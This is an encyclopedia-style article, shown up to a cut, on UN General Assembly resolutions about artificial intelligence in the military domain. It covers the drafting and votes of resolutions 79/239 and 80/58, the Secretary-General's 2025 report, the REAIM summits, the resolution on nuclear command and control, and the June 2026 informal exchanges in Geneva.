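# UN General Assembly resolutions on artificial intelligence in the military domain

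## From summits to the first UN resolution, 2023–2024

The United Nations General Assembly has considered military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) every year since 2024, each time on the basis of a draft resolution led by the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea. It adopted the first, resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), on 24 December 2024. Resolution 80/58 followed in 2025, and a third text was approved in committee in late October 2026. The resolutions address what diplomats call AI in the military domain, which ranges from logistics and intelligence analysis to software that helps officers choose targets. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action, are a narrower subject with separate UN talks.

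The General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, but it did not consider military uses as a whole until its seventy-ninth session, in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Before that, governments discussed military AI in smaller groups outside the UN.

### How a draft becomes a resolution

All 193 members of the General Assembly also sit on its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The committee meets each autumn. In 2024 it opened with a general debate on 7 October, moved on to thematic discussions and acted on all its drafts between 1 and 8 November, according to its report to the full Assembly, *General and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 2024). Any member state may submit a draft, and others may join as sponsors. The committee adopts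 many texts without a vote, but it holds a recorded vote if a delegation requests one. A delegation can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which lets a government object to part of a text while supporting the whole. Delegations may then give an explanation of vote, a formal statement of their reasons.

A text that the committee adopts is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, the plenary. The two bodies have the same members, so the plenary normally repeats the committee's decision. On 24 December, the chair told members that the plenary would proceed in the same manner as the committee, including by holding separate votes, and that a delegation should as far as possible explain its vote only once, according to the automatic transcript of the sitting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2024).

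Drafts that cost money also go through the Fifth Committee, which reviews budgets. The AI draft had a budget statement, so the Assembly did not act on it until 24 December, three weeks after adopting that year's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) on 2 December. Drafts on the effects of nuclear war, nuclear disarmament verification and nuclear-weapon-free zones were delayed along with it.

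Under the UN Charter, a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation that governments may ignore. The Assembly has more power within the UN itself. It approves the budget, can set up subsidiary bodies, and can entrust functions to the Secretary-General, who must carry them out. A resolution on military AI can therefore require the UN Secretariat to write a report or convene a meeting. Diplomats call such an instruction a mandate, and much of the bargaining over these texts concerns mandates.

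The more ambitious mandates create a body, such as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) or an open-ended working group (OEWG). Resolution 79/239 created neither, though both forms were in use when the AI draft came up. A GGE consists of experts whom states appoint to study a question and report on it. The GGEs on cyber security had a limited number of seats, while the GGE on LAWS is open to every party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which it meets. An OEWG is a General Assembly working group open to every UN member. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024) includes two texts on OEWGs from that autumn. The committee adopted one, on the existing OEWG on cyber security, without a vote, and the other, on an OEWG to prevent an arms race in outer space, by 168 votes to 2.

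### The summits and the Political Declaration

Autonomous weapons had dominated the UN's work on AI and weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then established a Group of Governmental Experts in late 2016. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*). Afina and Persi Paoli caution that not all military AI is a LAWS and that not every LAWS involves AI. A system that ranks intelligence reports, or proposes a strike to a commander who then decides, falls outside the definition no matter how much it influences the decision.

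Other UN bodies addressed the wider subject in limited ways. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council asked its advisory committee of experts to study the human rights implications of new military technologies, and on 18 July 2023 the fifteen-member Security Council held a single meeting on AI.

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with the Republic of Korea as co-host. Companies and researchers led some of the sessions alongside states, and the governments' segment ended with a Call to Action that over 50 states endorsed. The Dutch government also launched a Global Commission there to draw up recommendations.

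At the same summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it amended in November 2023. The declaration is a set of voluntary commitments that states can endorse. Afina and Persi Paoli single out its paragraphs on transparent documentation of design and data, rigorous testing across a system's life cycle, and safeguards against failure. By May 2025, over 50 states had endorsed the declaration, and three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, were following up on it.

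The fifty-odd endorsing states make up little more than a quarter of the UN's membership. In the first half of 2024 the Dutch and Korean governments tried to involve more states through five regional consultations, held in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online for Europe and North America. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the autonomous UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five and described them in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. Both governments fund her programme, which could bias her account, but it doesn't hide the disagreements. She reports that states across the regions accepted that military AI must comply with international law. They wanted regular, formal channels for sharing information and building capacity, and they wanted the many forums on the subject to complement one another. They differed over risks, resources, legal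 traditions and the "desired endgame", meaning what the discussions should eventually produce.

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and issued a Blueprint for Action. Later that month, heads of state and government at the UN adopted the Pact for the Future, in which they decided to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI. On 15 October, the Dutch and Korean delegations submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee.

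Twenty-two states sponsored that draft, numbered L.43, when it was submitted. The UN General Assembly document lists Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the United States among them. It also lists Chile, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye, four of the five countries that had co-hosted the regional consultations. On the day of the vote, the Dutch representative said the draft had more than 60 co-sponsors, according to the UN's meeting summary, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Korean representative said its purpose was to bring many countries into the dialogue.

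### What resolution 79/239 contains

The resolution has eighteen preambular paragraphs, which set out premises, and nine operative ones, which set out what the Assembly decides, requests or recommends.

In operative paragraph 1, which the first preambular paragraph matches almost word for word, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI in the military domain, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and international human rights law. The preamble lists eleven stages of that life cycle, from "pre-design" through testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning, so the affirmation covers the design and purchase of a system as well as its use. However, it states that international law applies to "matters governed by it", which is close to a tautology and leaves open which body of law governs which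 use. A government that thinks human rights law gives way on the battlefield could therefore vote for the paragraph without changing its position.

The second preambular paragraph introduces "responsible application" and explains it as the use of human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy AI in compliance with international law, but it gives no test for any of these qualities. The ninth comes closest to a standard of conduct. It cites the need for states to put safeguards in place, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. However, this need appears in the preamble as something of which the Assembly is "mindful", and the paragraph refers each state to its own existing obligations.

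States have begun to build AI into weapons and the systems that support military operations. The Assembly cited possible benefits, including better compliance with humanitarian law and protection of civilians. It also cited the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of the technology to non-state actors. Biased data, it added, may cause harm with regard to gender, race or age.

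In operative paragraphs 2 to 5, the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges at every level from national to global, to keep assessing the implications in relevant forums, and to convene exchanges on responsible application with academia, civil society and the private sector, including within the UN. It also encouraged the Secretariat to share knowledge and raise awareness, such as through a series of exchanges, but "through voluntary contributions", so the work depends on donors.

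In paragraph 6, the Assembly uses a stronger verb and "resolves to bridge the divides between countries" with regard to responsible AI in the military domain. But it asks only that states cooperate voluntarily by sharing good practices and lessons learned with developing countries. The preamble refers to digital and AI divides in whole societies and economies, while the operative text covers only knowledge of how to use military AI responsibly. It contains no fund and no commitment to transfer technology.

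In paragraph 7, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on the opportunities and challenges for international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". He was to submit a substantive report to the next session that summarised those views, catalogued "existing and emerging normative proposals", and annexed the submissions. The report appeared in 2025. In paragraph 8, the Assembly asked him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry as well. These contributions go into the annex, while the summary covers what states submit. Afina and Persi Paoli welcome such open calls but complain that it is unclear how far outside contributions shape the final report, and that many technical experts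 never hear of the call or lack the capacity to answer it. Paragraph 9, the last, puts the subject on the agenda of the following session.

The limit on LAWS applies only to the Secretary-General's report. The resolution's statements on law and life cycle cover weapons of every kind, and its preamble expressly mentions weapon systems. A separate preambular paragraph praises the GGE on LAWS and asks for "complementarity" between its work and the broader discussion. This division of labour was useful to the sponsors because governments that wanted to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW, where parties decide by consensus, had less reason to see the new resolution as a way to bypass it.

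The resolution does not define artificial intelligence, and UNODA notes that no universally agreed definition exists. It also does not define "military domain", except to exclude civilian AI, although the question of where that boundary lies had come up in the regional consultations. The Latin American meeting had extended its discussion to policing and border security. The resolution does not prohibit any system or use, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Most importantly, it gives nobody a mandate to negotiate. The Secretary-General may catalogue proposals for norms, and states may then discuss the catalogue.

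The December resolution matches the October draft, L.43, word for word, although several other drafts that session were revised before the committee acted on them. The sponsors had evidently settled on a text that most governments could accept, and they made no concessions to win over the few others.

### The votes of November and December 2024

The committee voted on 6 November and adopted the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record kept by a civil society group that follows the committee, names Russia, Iran and Israel as the delegations that asked for votes. Thirteen paragraphs went to a separate vote before the text as a whole, with these results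 in the committee's report:

| Paragraph | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | International law applies | 141–0–14 | None |
| Preamble 2 | Responsible application | 146–2–8 | Iran, Russia |
| Preamble 5 | Implications for peace and arms control | 146–0–10 | None |
| Preamble 8 | Risks and concerns | 146–1–10 | Russia |
| Preamble 9 | Safeguards, human judgment and control | 146–2–9 | Iran, Russia |
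| Preamble 14 | Existing national and international efforts | 147–0–10 | None |
| Preamble 15 | Pact for the Future | 149–0–8 | None |
| Operative 1 | International law applies | 142–0–15 | None |
| Operative 2 | Efforts at all levels | 148–0–9 | None |
| Operative 5 | Exchanges on responsible application | 143–2–11 | Iran, Russia |
| Operative 6 | Divides between countries | 143–2–10 | Iran, Russia |
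| Operative 7 | Secretary-General's report | 144–2–11 | Argentina, Israel |
| Operative 8 | Views of organisations, scientists and industry | 144–1–9 | Russia |

According to Reaching Critical Will, eight delegations explained their votes: Algeria, Argentina, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Mexico and Russia. The separate votes on paragraphs show fairly precisely which wording governments disliked, but give little indication of why.

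Iran opposed only the four paragraphs that contain the word "responsible". Russia opposed the same four, as well as the list of risks and the invitation to non-state contributors, and abstained on the other seven paragraphs. The word "responsible" appears in the titles of the REAIM summits and the American declaration, and both governments were most likely refusing to let the vocabulary of those initiatives into a UN text.

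In the same session, Russia also voted against the committee's draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) describes the goal of that draft as unacceptable. Russia still submitted its views for the Secretary-General's report in 2025, citing paragraph 7, and said it was interested in further substantive discussion "at the relevant international venues". North Korea's reasons are less clear because it took no part in the separate votes and is not on the list of delegations that explained their positions.

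A different and larger group of fifteen states, including Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran and Russia, abstained on operative paragraph 1, which concerns the applicable law. India explained its objection a year later, when it abstained on the corresponding paragraphs of the second resolution. India (2025) held that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, that India does not accept obligations under human rights law in that context, and that human rights law is in any case outside the First Committee's remit. The 2024 paragraph refers to human rights law in the same way, so India very probably abstained that year for the same reason. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, voted for both paragraphs on law and abstained on the resolution as a whole.

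Argentina and Israel voted for the resolution but against the paragraph requesting a report, the only one that would put a catalogue of possible norms before the Assembly. Mexico also voted for the resolution but abstained on the definition of responsible application and on the paragraph acknowledging existing efforts. Some abstentions probably mean very little, since Bhutan and Fiji abstained on all thirteen paragraphs but voted for the resolution as a whole.

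In the autumn of 2024, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, voted for the text as a whole and for each of the thirteen paragraphs, including the language on human judgment and control.

The plenary adopted the resolution on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. According to the UN General Assembly's roll call, North Korea and Russia again voted against it, while Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Syria, which had abstained in November, didn't vote. The resolution received six fewer votes in favour than in committee because of changes in attendance; no supporter switched to abstaining or voting against. Thirteen states that had supported the draft in committee, including Senegal and Uganda, didn't vote, while seven that had been absent in November, including Mali and Tanzania, voted in favour.

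## The Secretary-General's report and the second resolution, 2025

On 12 February 2025, UNODA sent a formal note to every member and observer state asking for its views on military AI, as resolution 79/239 required. It also wrote to the outside contributors named in the resolution, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Secretary-General's report (A/80/78), dated 5 June 2025, contains the replies that arrived by 11 April. UNODA said it would post later replies on its website.

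By the April date, 31 of the 193 member states had replied, along with the European Union. They included China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, which had sponsored the resolution that asked for the report. Fifteen of the 31 states were European, and Egypt was the only African one. Argentina and Israel sent views although they had opposed the request for a report. Russia had voted against the resolution but welcomed it at the start of its reply. Eighteen organisations also contributed, including twelve from civil society and one company, Microsoft.

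Most of the report summarizes what states wrote, "without prejudice to their individual positions". The summary names no government and uses phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", so readers cannot tell from it how widely governments share a view, and have to check the annexed replies to see who expressed it. For example, the call to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI matches China's reply, and the warning against discriminatory export controls matches Egypt's. The last twelve paragraphs are the Secretary-General's own conclusions, which no government has to accept.

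### Opportunities, risks and a catalogue of proposals

States saw speed and scale as the main military benefits of AI. They described systems that search large volumes of intelligence, predict when equipment will fail, plan supplies and train personnel. Some argued that AI could improve compliance with humanitarian law, because commanders who know more about where civilians are can take better precautions. States also mentioned using AI to monitor ceasefires, verify arms control agreements and investigate civilian casualties.

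Many of the risks come from the same speed. If AI shortens the time for a decision, officers have less chance to notice a mistake or call off an escalation. States also worried about operators trusting a machine too readily, errors in selecting targets, and data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a system learns from. Some feared that AI would help armed groups acquire weapons, including biological ones. According to the summary, no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons with AI capabilities.

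The catalogue of "existing and emerging normative proposals" takes up twelve paragraphs. Some entries are fairly concrete: legal reviews of new weapons, testing throughout a system's life, training for operators, clear operational limits, and secure ways to disable a system when it is retired. Others are single words, such as "transparency" or "equity". The catalogue also records that many states wanted human control at all times, while others considered terms such as "meaningful human control" poorly defined. One view was that this term could hamper legitimate research. UNODA did not rank or merge the proposals, so the catalogue is closer to a list of topics for discussion than to a draft set of norms.

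States also disagreed about what should come next. Some wanted a binding instrument, while others saw no present need for new law. Several wanted norms, rules and principles that might later become the basis of legal commitments, but several others opposed any such norms on "responsible" use. Proposed forums included a new OEWG, the UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC), and the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. One view was that any new UN process would be inappropriate for now.

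In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General recommended that states take "concrete steps" at the Assembly's next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, but he did not specify its form, mandate or timetable. He called the Assembly's affirmation of international law an important baseline and said that important questions remained open about how the law applies. He also went beyond the focus the Assembly had requested, describing machines with the power and discretion to take human lives as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons.

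### Where governments disagreed

The replies of six governments show how far apart they were on human control, law and forum:

| State | Human control | New or existing law | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Humans ultimately responsible; weapons under human control | Existing law, with guidelines and national rules | UN role and inclusive platforms; no body named |
| Russia | Humans responsible; each state chooses the form of control | Existing law is enough; even voluntary norms are premature | GGE on LAWS and the UNDC; no new forum |
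| India | Human judgment and oversight essential | Existing humanitarian law; "appropriate" regulation of uses, not of the technology | None named |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement that varies with context | Existing law, with norms of behaviour and confidence-building measures | Existing processes, including UN talks on the report |
| Netherlands | Judgment and control decided case by case | Existing law, with flexible safeguards | Inclusive global dialogue; no UN body named |
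| Egypt | Judgment, intervention, oversight and control throughout the life cycle | Binding ban on LAWS without human control; new international rules | A single UN process open to all states |

All six accept that humans remain responsible, but they differ over what this obliges a government to do. The Netherlands argued that more human control does not ensure more responsible AI, because the right degree depends on the system and the operation. Russia listed several ways to exercise control, including testing a system, restricting its targets, area and time of operation, and being able to switch it off. The two positions are closer than the countries' votes suggest, since both allow the form of control to vary. However, the Netherlands wanted states to establish safeguards, such as the ability to trace how a system reached its output. Russia wanted to leave the methods to each state and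 rejected "traceability" and "context-appropriate" control as terms with no legal bearing. Egypt distrusted such freedom, warning that governments may claim in their doctrine to maintain human control while being tempted to make their weapons more autonomous.

Russia and Iran both objected to the idea of "responsible" military AI, but for nearly opposite legal reasons, so a compromise on that word would not satisfy both. Russia considered existing international law fully applicable and saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Iran thought it premature to say that existing law fully applied, and preferred new, legally binding arrangements to voluntary norms.

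In its April 2025 reply, the Republic of Korea, one of the resolution's two lead sponsors, considered it premature to establish "legally binding instruments or norms" before states shared an understanding of what responsible military AI is. It wanted discussions to proceed incrementally, though norms may still have been a long-term aim.

States that wanted UN talks disagreed about the forum. Singapore viewed an OEWG on military AI favourably. Pakistan preferred to divide the work among existing bodies, with nuclear risks going to the Conference on Disarmament, and mentioned an OEWG only as a possible later step. Russia called the GGE on LAWS the best forum because it balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests and decides by consensus. Egypt had already argued that the group's membership is not universal, that its mandate does not cover the wider subject, and that it has produced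 no tangible results.

### The Red Cross and the critics of AI targeting

The ICRC, which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, wrote that existing humanitarian law does not prohibit military AI but does require people to make the legal judgments. A commander who plans an attack must determine whether it is lawful and cannot hand that duty to a computer.

The ICRC was especially concerned about decision-support systems, which combine sources such as satellite images, social media and phone signals to produce analyses or recommendations. An officer under pressure may accept the output even when other information contradicts it, becoming what the ICRC called a "human rubber stamp". A system's training data may also no longer describe the battlefield, because an enemy adapts once fighting begins. The ICRC accepted that careful use could help protect civilians, for instance by gathering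 information about where they are.

It also wanted new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. It asked states to integrate these rules into the broader discussion of military AI. Mexico and Egypt also opposed leaving LAWS out.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts founded in 2009, made a more radical criticism of AI-enabled targeting. It argued that to train such a system, someone must first sort people into categories such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group, based on their digital traces. These categories are vague and outsiders cannot inspect them. The system then finds more people who resemble the examples, so people come under suspicion through statistical association rather than because anyone has observed an actual threat. Because the system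 generates targets quickly, human checks become nominal. ICRAC cited Human Rights Watch research on Israeli operations in Gaza and concluded that militaries must not use AI in targeting insofar as this is shown to violate international law.

This conflicts with the Dutch and Korean view that AI can help distinguish civilians from combatants. Neither side supplied error rates from real operations, so their replies do not settle the matter. But ICRAC's point about categories is serious, because better sensors and faster analysis can reduce mistakes about where a person is or what they are carrying, yet cannot correct a poor definition of who counts as a combatant.

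### What resolution 80/58 adds

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea submitted their second draft, L.46, on 14 October 2025. The Dutch representative told the First Committee that its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The sponsors proposed to move step by step and did not "presume a fixed endpoint". By then 63 member states had joined as co-sponsors.

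The new resolution again affirmed that international law applies and kept the language of responsible application. Its practical measures are in operative paragraphs 9 and 10. In paragraph 9, quoted on UNODA's page for the meeting, the Assembly decided to convene the exchanges so that states could "further share perspectives" on the Secretary-General's report. The subjects follow the report's headings: opportunities and challenges, normative proposals, and next steps. UNODA was to support the meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary in autumn 2026.

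Paragraph 10 set the meeting's length at three days and opened it to full participation by all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry. The UN Secretariat planned two three-hour sessions a day with interpretation in all six official languages, at an extra cost of about $78,000. It warned that it could carry out the mandate only if the UN had enough cash.

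The three-day meeting was a concrete step, but much less than the dedicated process the Secretary-General had recommended. The resolution did not task participants with agreeing on recommendations, and UNODA's factual summary does not commit governments to anything. The sponsors evidently preferred a modest mandate with wide support to a working group that more states might have opposed.

### The votes and the American reversal

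The committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 with 5 votes against and 5 abstentions. The transcript gives 163 votes in favour, while Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives 166. On 1 December the plenary adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* confirms. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

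Eight more states voted for the second resolution in the plenary than had voted for the first in 2024, but the number voting against rose from two to five. Argentina, Israel and the United States had all voted for the first resolution. Before approving the draft as a whole, the committee held fourteen separate votes on its paragraphs. It kept the paragraph convening the exchanges by 148 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, and the one on their length and participants by 143 to 4, with 7 abstentions.

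The American delegation's main objection was that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, which it considered a threat to national sovereignty and innovation. In its *Explanation of vote*, it announced that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In the committee room, the delegation also rejected the inclusion of human rights law as relevant to the subject, an objection missing from the written version.

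The US reversal followed a change of administration in Washington, which brought a different view of UN involvement in AI. The change in the text cannot account for it, because the first draft, which the United States had sponsored, also named human rights law, and the second added a short meeting with no mandate to negotiate or regulate. Klare connects the vote with President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, and with industry claims that even mild international controls would hold back development.

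The US delegation welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN and presented the United States as the "gold standard" for military use, pointing to its policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles. On the same morning, it joined the consensus on a new permanent UN mechanism for cyber security, with reservations about cost and some of the language. Its decisive objection was apparently to starting UN governance of AI, rather than to every UN process on a new technology.

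### Why Russia voted no, and what supporters disliked

Russia's objections were more detailed, and most had already appeared in its April reply. According to UN Transcripts, its representative described "responsible use" as an exclusively Western approach with criteria unknown to humanitarian law. He objected to references to the REAIM summits, which Russia considers non-inclusive, and to the participation of companies and civil society. He also said the draft exaggerated the risks of AI, which Russia believes can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. He considered it counterproductive to apply human rights law to military AI.

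Russia also objected to the Geneva meeting, arguing that states could hold the same discussion in the UNDC at no additional cost and that the draft did not make clear how the talks would be structured, what status the final report would have or who would approve it. It feared a repeat of the consultations on LAWS in New York in May 2025, where, by its account, a limited number of states restated familiar positions. The objection to cost is hard to take seriously at $78,000, but the procedural objection is stronger because the draft gave states no role in approving UNODA's summary and did not settle what they should do with it.

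Some supporters were dissatisfied too. Mexico voted for the resolution but abstained on several paragraphs, including the one on responsible application, because states had not agreed on what "responsible" meant. It also saw an imbalance between countries that already use military AI and those that do not, and regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt, a member of the sponsors' core group, voted for every paragraph but wanted stronger wording on human control and more emphasis on risks than on opportunities. A change that satisfied Egypt or Mexico would probably have strengthened Russia's objections.

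### The resolution on nuclear command and control

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led a separate draft, L.56, on AI in the systems governments use to control nuclear weapons and communicate orders about them (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The First Committee had approved it by 1 November, when the Japanese broadcaster NHK published *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It adopted resolution 80/58 the same day.

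Its language is much stronger. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Resolution 80/58 covers a far wider range of technology but makes no comparable demand.

France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained. They may not all reject human control. The United Kingdom had written in its reply to the Secretary-General that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.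 It may have objected to the Assembly making such a demand, or to the demand covering whole command and communications systems rather than only the decision to launch.

RSIS nevertheless saw the resolution as a platform for further multilateral dialogue. In April 2026 the James Martin Center included the resolution in its briefing book on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is unclear whether the sponsors pursued a follow-up resolution that autumn.

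## The Geneva talks and the third resolution, 2026

In February 2026, four months before the Geneva meeting, the REAIM process, which is outside the UN, held its third summit in A Coruña, Spain. About 1,200 people took part, and more than 80 governments sent delegations. The summit ended with a list of recommendations, *Pathways to Action*. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the German technology site heise, that only 35 of some 80 states signed it. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026), Russia could not sign because the organisers had excluded it over its invasion of Ukraine.

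The recommendations were mild and non-binding, and none would prohibit a weapon. Under them, governments should assess the risks of military AI in more detail and keep their national policies within international law. Armed forces should assess a system before using it in operations, and document how they reach decisions with automated weapons so that it remains clear who was responsible. Still, fewer states signed than had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague three years earlier. China did not sign, although it had voted for both UN resolutions. Some governments may dislike the summits more than the content, but the large majorities for the UN resolutions are clearly a poor guide to how many states would accept even voluntary recommendations about how their forces work.

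Participants at the summit also disagreed about human control. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must trigger every weapon was outdated because it no longer holds even for conventional systems. He wanted rules that define responsibility throughout the chain of command and a system's life. Denise Garcia, who represented the Global Commission that the Dutch government had launched in 2023, wanted firmer limits, with a ban on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons and binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The commission's 2025 report lists many systems already in service, including the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to NATO, and ChatBIT, a Chinese language model built on Meta's Llama. Ermert saw the length of that list as a measure of how far diplomacy has fallen behind.

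During the Geneva talks in June, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Some observers had expected the A Coruña summit to be the last. Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the Political Declaration it had led, although the text had gained considerable support among like-minded governments.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges of 15–17 June 2026 were the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI as a whole, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the official agenda, divides eighteen hours of meeting time into thirteen sessions:

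| Subject | Sessions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and general statements | 1 | 2 |
| Terms and concepts | 1 | 1 |
| Current developments and trends | 1 | 1.5 |
| Life cycle of military AI | 3 | 4.5 |
| AI and other technologies | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cooperation and capacity-building | 1 | 1.5 |
| Existing initiatives | 2 | 2 |
| Normative proposals | 1 | 1 |
| Next steps | 1 | 2 |
| Closing remarks | 1 | 1 |

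Delegations had one hour to discuss the catalogue of proposed norms that resolution 79/239 had commissioned, and a quarter of the meeting to discuss the life cycle. That was too little time for a government to defend a norm, answer objections and adjust the wording.

Many governments from every region took part, but the United States did not. According to Just Security, its absence was consistent with its objections in 2025. Earlier in 2026, the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UNDC, which then met only informally to discuss its working methods. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta report in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces did not participate actively in Geneva either.

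The absences mattered because much of the discussion was about American technology. Experts described automatic targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. No American official was there to explain how operators checked its output, or to dispute what others said about it. China used the opportunity to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies.

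Russia, which had voted against holding the meeting, attended and submitted a working paper. Its delegation did not object to a multilateral dialogue, provided that it worked by consensus, was inclusive and involved all the major powers. It called the REAIM process "destructive" and an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. The consensus rule would give Russia a veto over any result, and requiring all the major powers to take part would let the United States hold up the talks by boycotting them. Russia's position was still softer than its 2025 vote had suggested.

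### Definitions, the life cycle and nuclear weapons

For the session on terms, UNODA asked delegations what the "military domain" is, what "responsibility" means within it and how AI safety differs from AI security. Engineers often use "safety" for preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against attack, but diplomats in disarmament talks use "security" for relations between states. Two delegations can therefore appear to agree when they do not. The boundary of the military domain has more practical consequences, because a government could accept a norm and then argue that its border surveillance or intelligence software falls outside that domain. The meeting did not settle the boundary, and Joris and colleagues write that by the last afternoon it had raised more questions than it had answered.

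The life-cycle sessions followed the eleven stages listed in the resolutions. The session on the first five, from pre-design to testing, concentrated on data. If developers train a system on data that represent one region or population poorly, the fault may appear only in operations, when it is much harder to correct. UNODA invited states to describe how they test military AI for reliability and legal compliance, and where those tests fall short. These exchanges could be useful even without a norm, but the states with the most experience also have the most reason to keep their methods secret.

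Participants then discussed deployment and use, covering both the use of force and decision-support systems. According to Klare, many governments and civil society participants raised concerns about speed, escalation and error, similar to those in the Secretary-General's report. The war in Iran had made these concerns more concrete.

The last life-cycle session dealt with sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Its agenda covered practical questions that receive little attention in debates about human control: what a government must know before buying a system, how it can prevent illegal transfers, and what should lead it to withdraw a system from service.

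In the session on other technologies, delegations could raise the combination of AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and with cyber operations. UNODA asked whether the existing regimes against such weapons could cope with AI, and what lessons the conventions on biological and chemical weapons offered. Most of the debate over the three days concerned conventional warfare, but some participants warned that AI in nuclear command and control could cause escalation. Many insisted that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing on a text is harder than agreeing on that principle, and in 2025 all the nuclear-armed states opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained on it.

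### Capacity gaps

Resolution 79/239 referred to bridging divides between countries, mainly by sharing knowledge. The Geneva agenda contained more specific questions about the stages of the life cycle at which states most urgently lack skills, and about whether training workshops, technical toolkits or exchanges between officials would help most.

In *Executive Summary*, a policy brief based on her remarks at the meeting, Irma Arguello pointed out that a state that buys military AI may also become dependent on its supplier. She recommended checks on suppliers before purchase, systems that the buyer can audit, procedures for communicating about incidents, and secure decommissioning. She also drew up five questions for governments to ask before they sign a contract.

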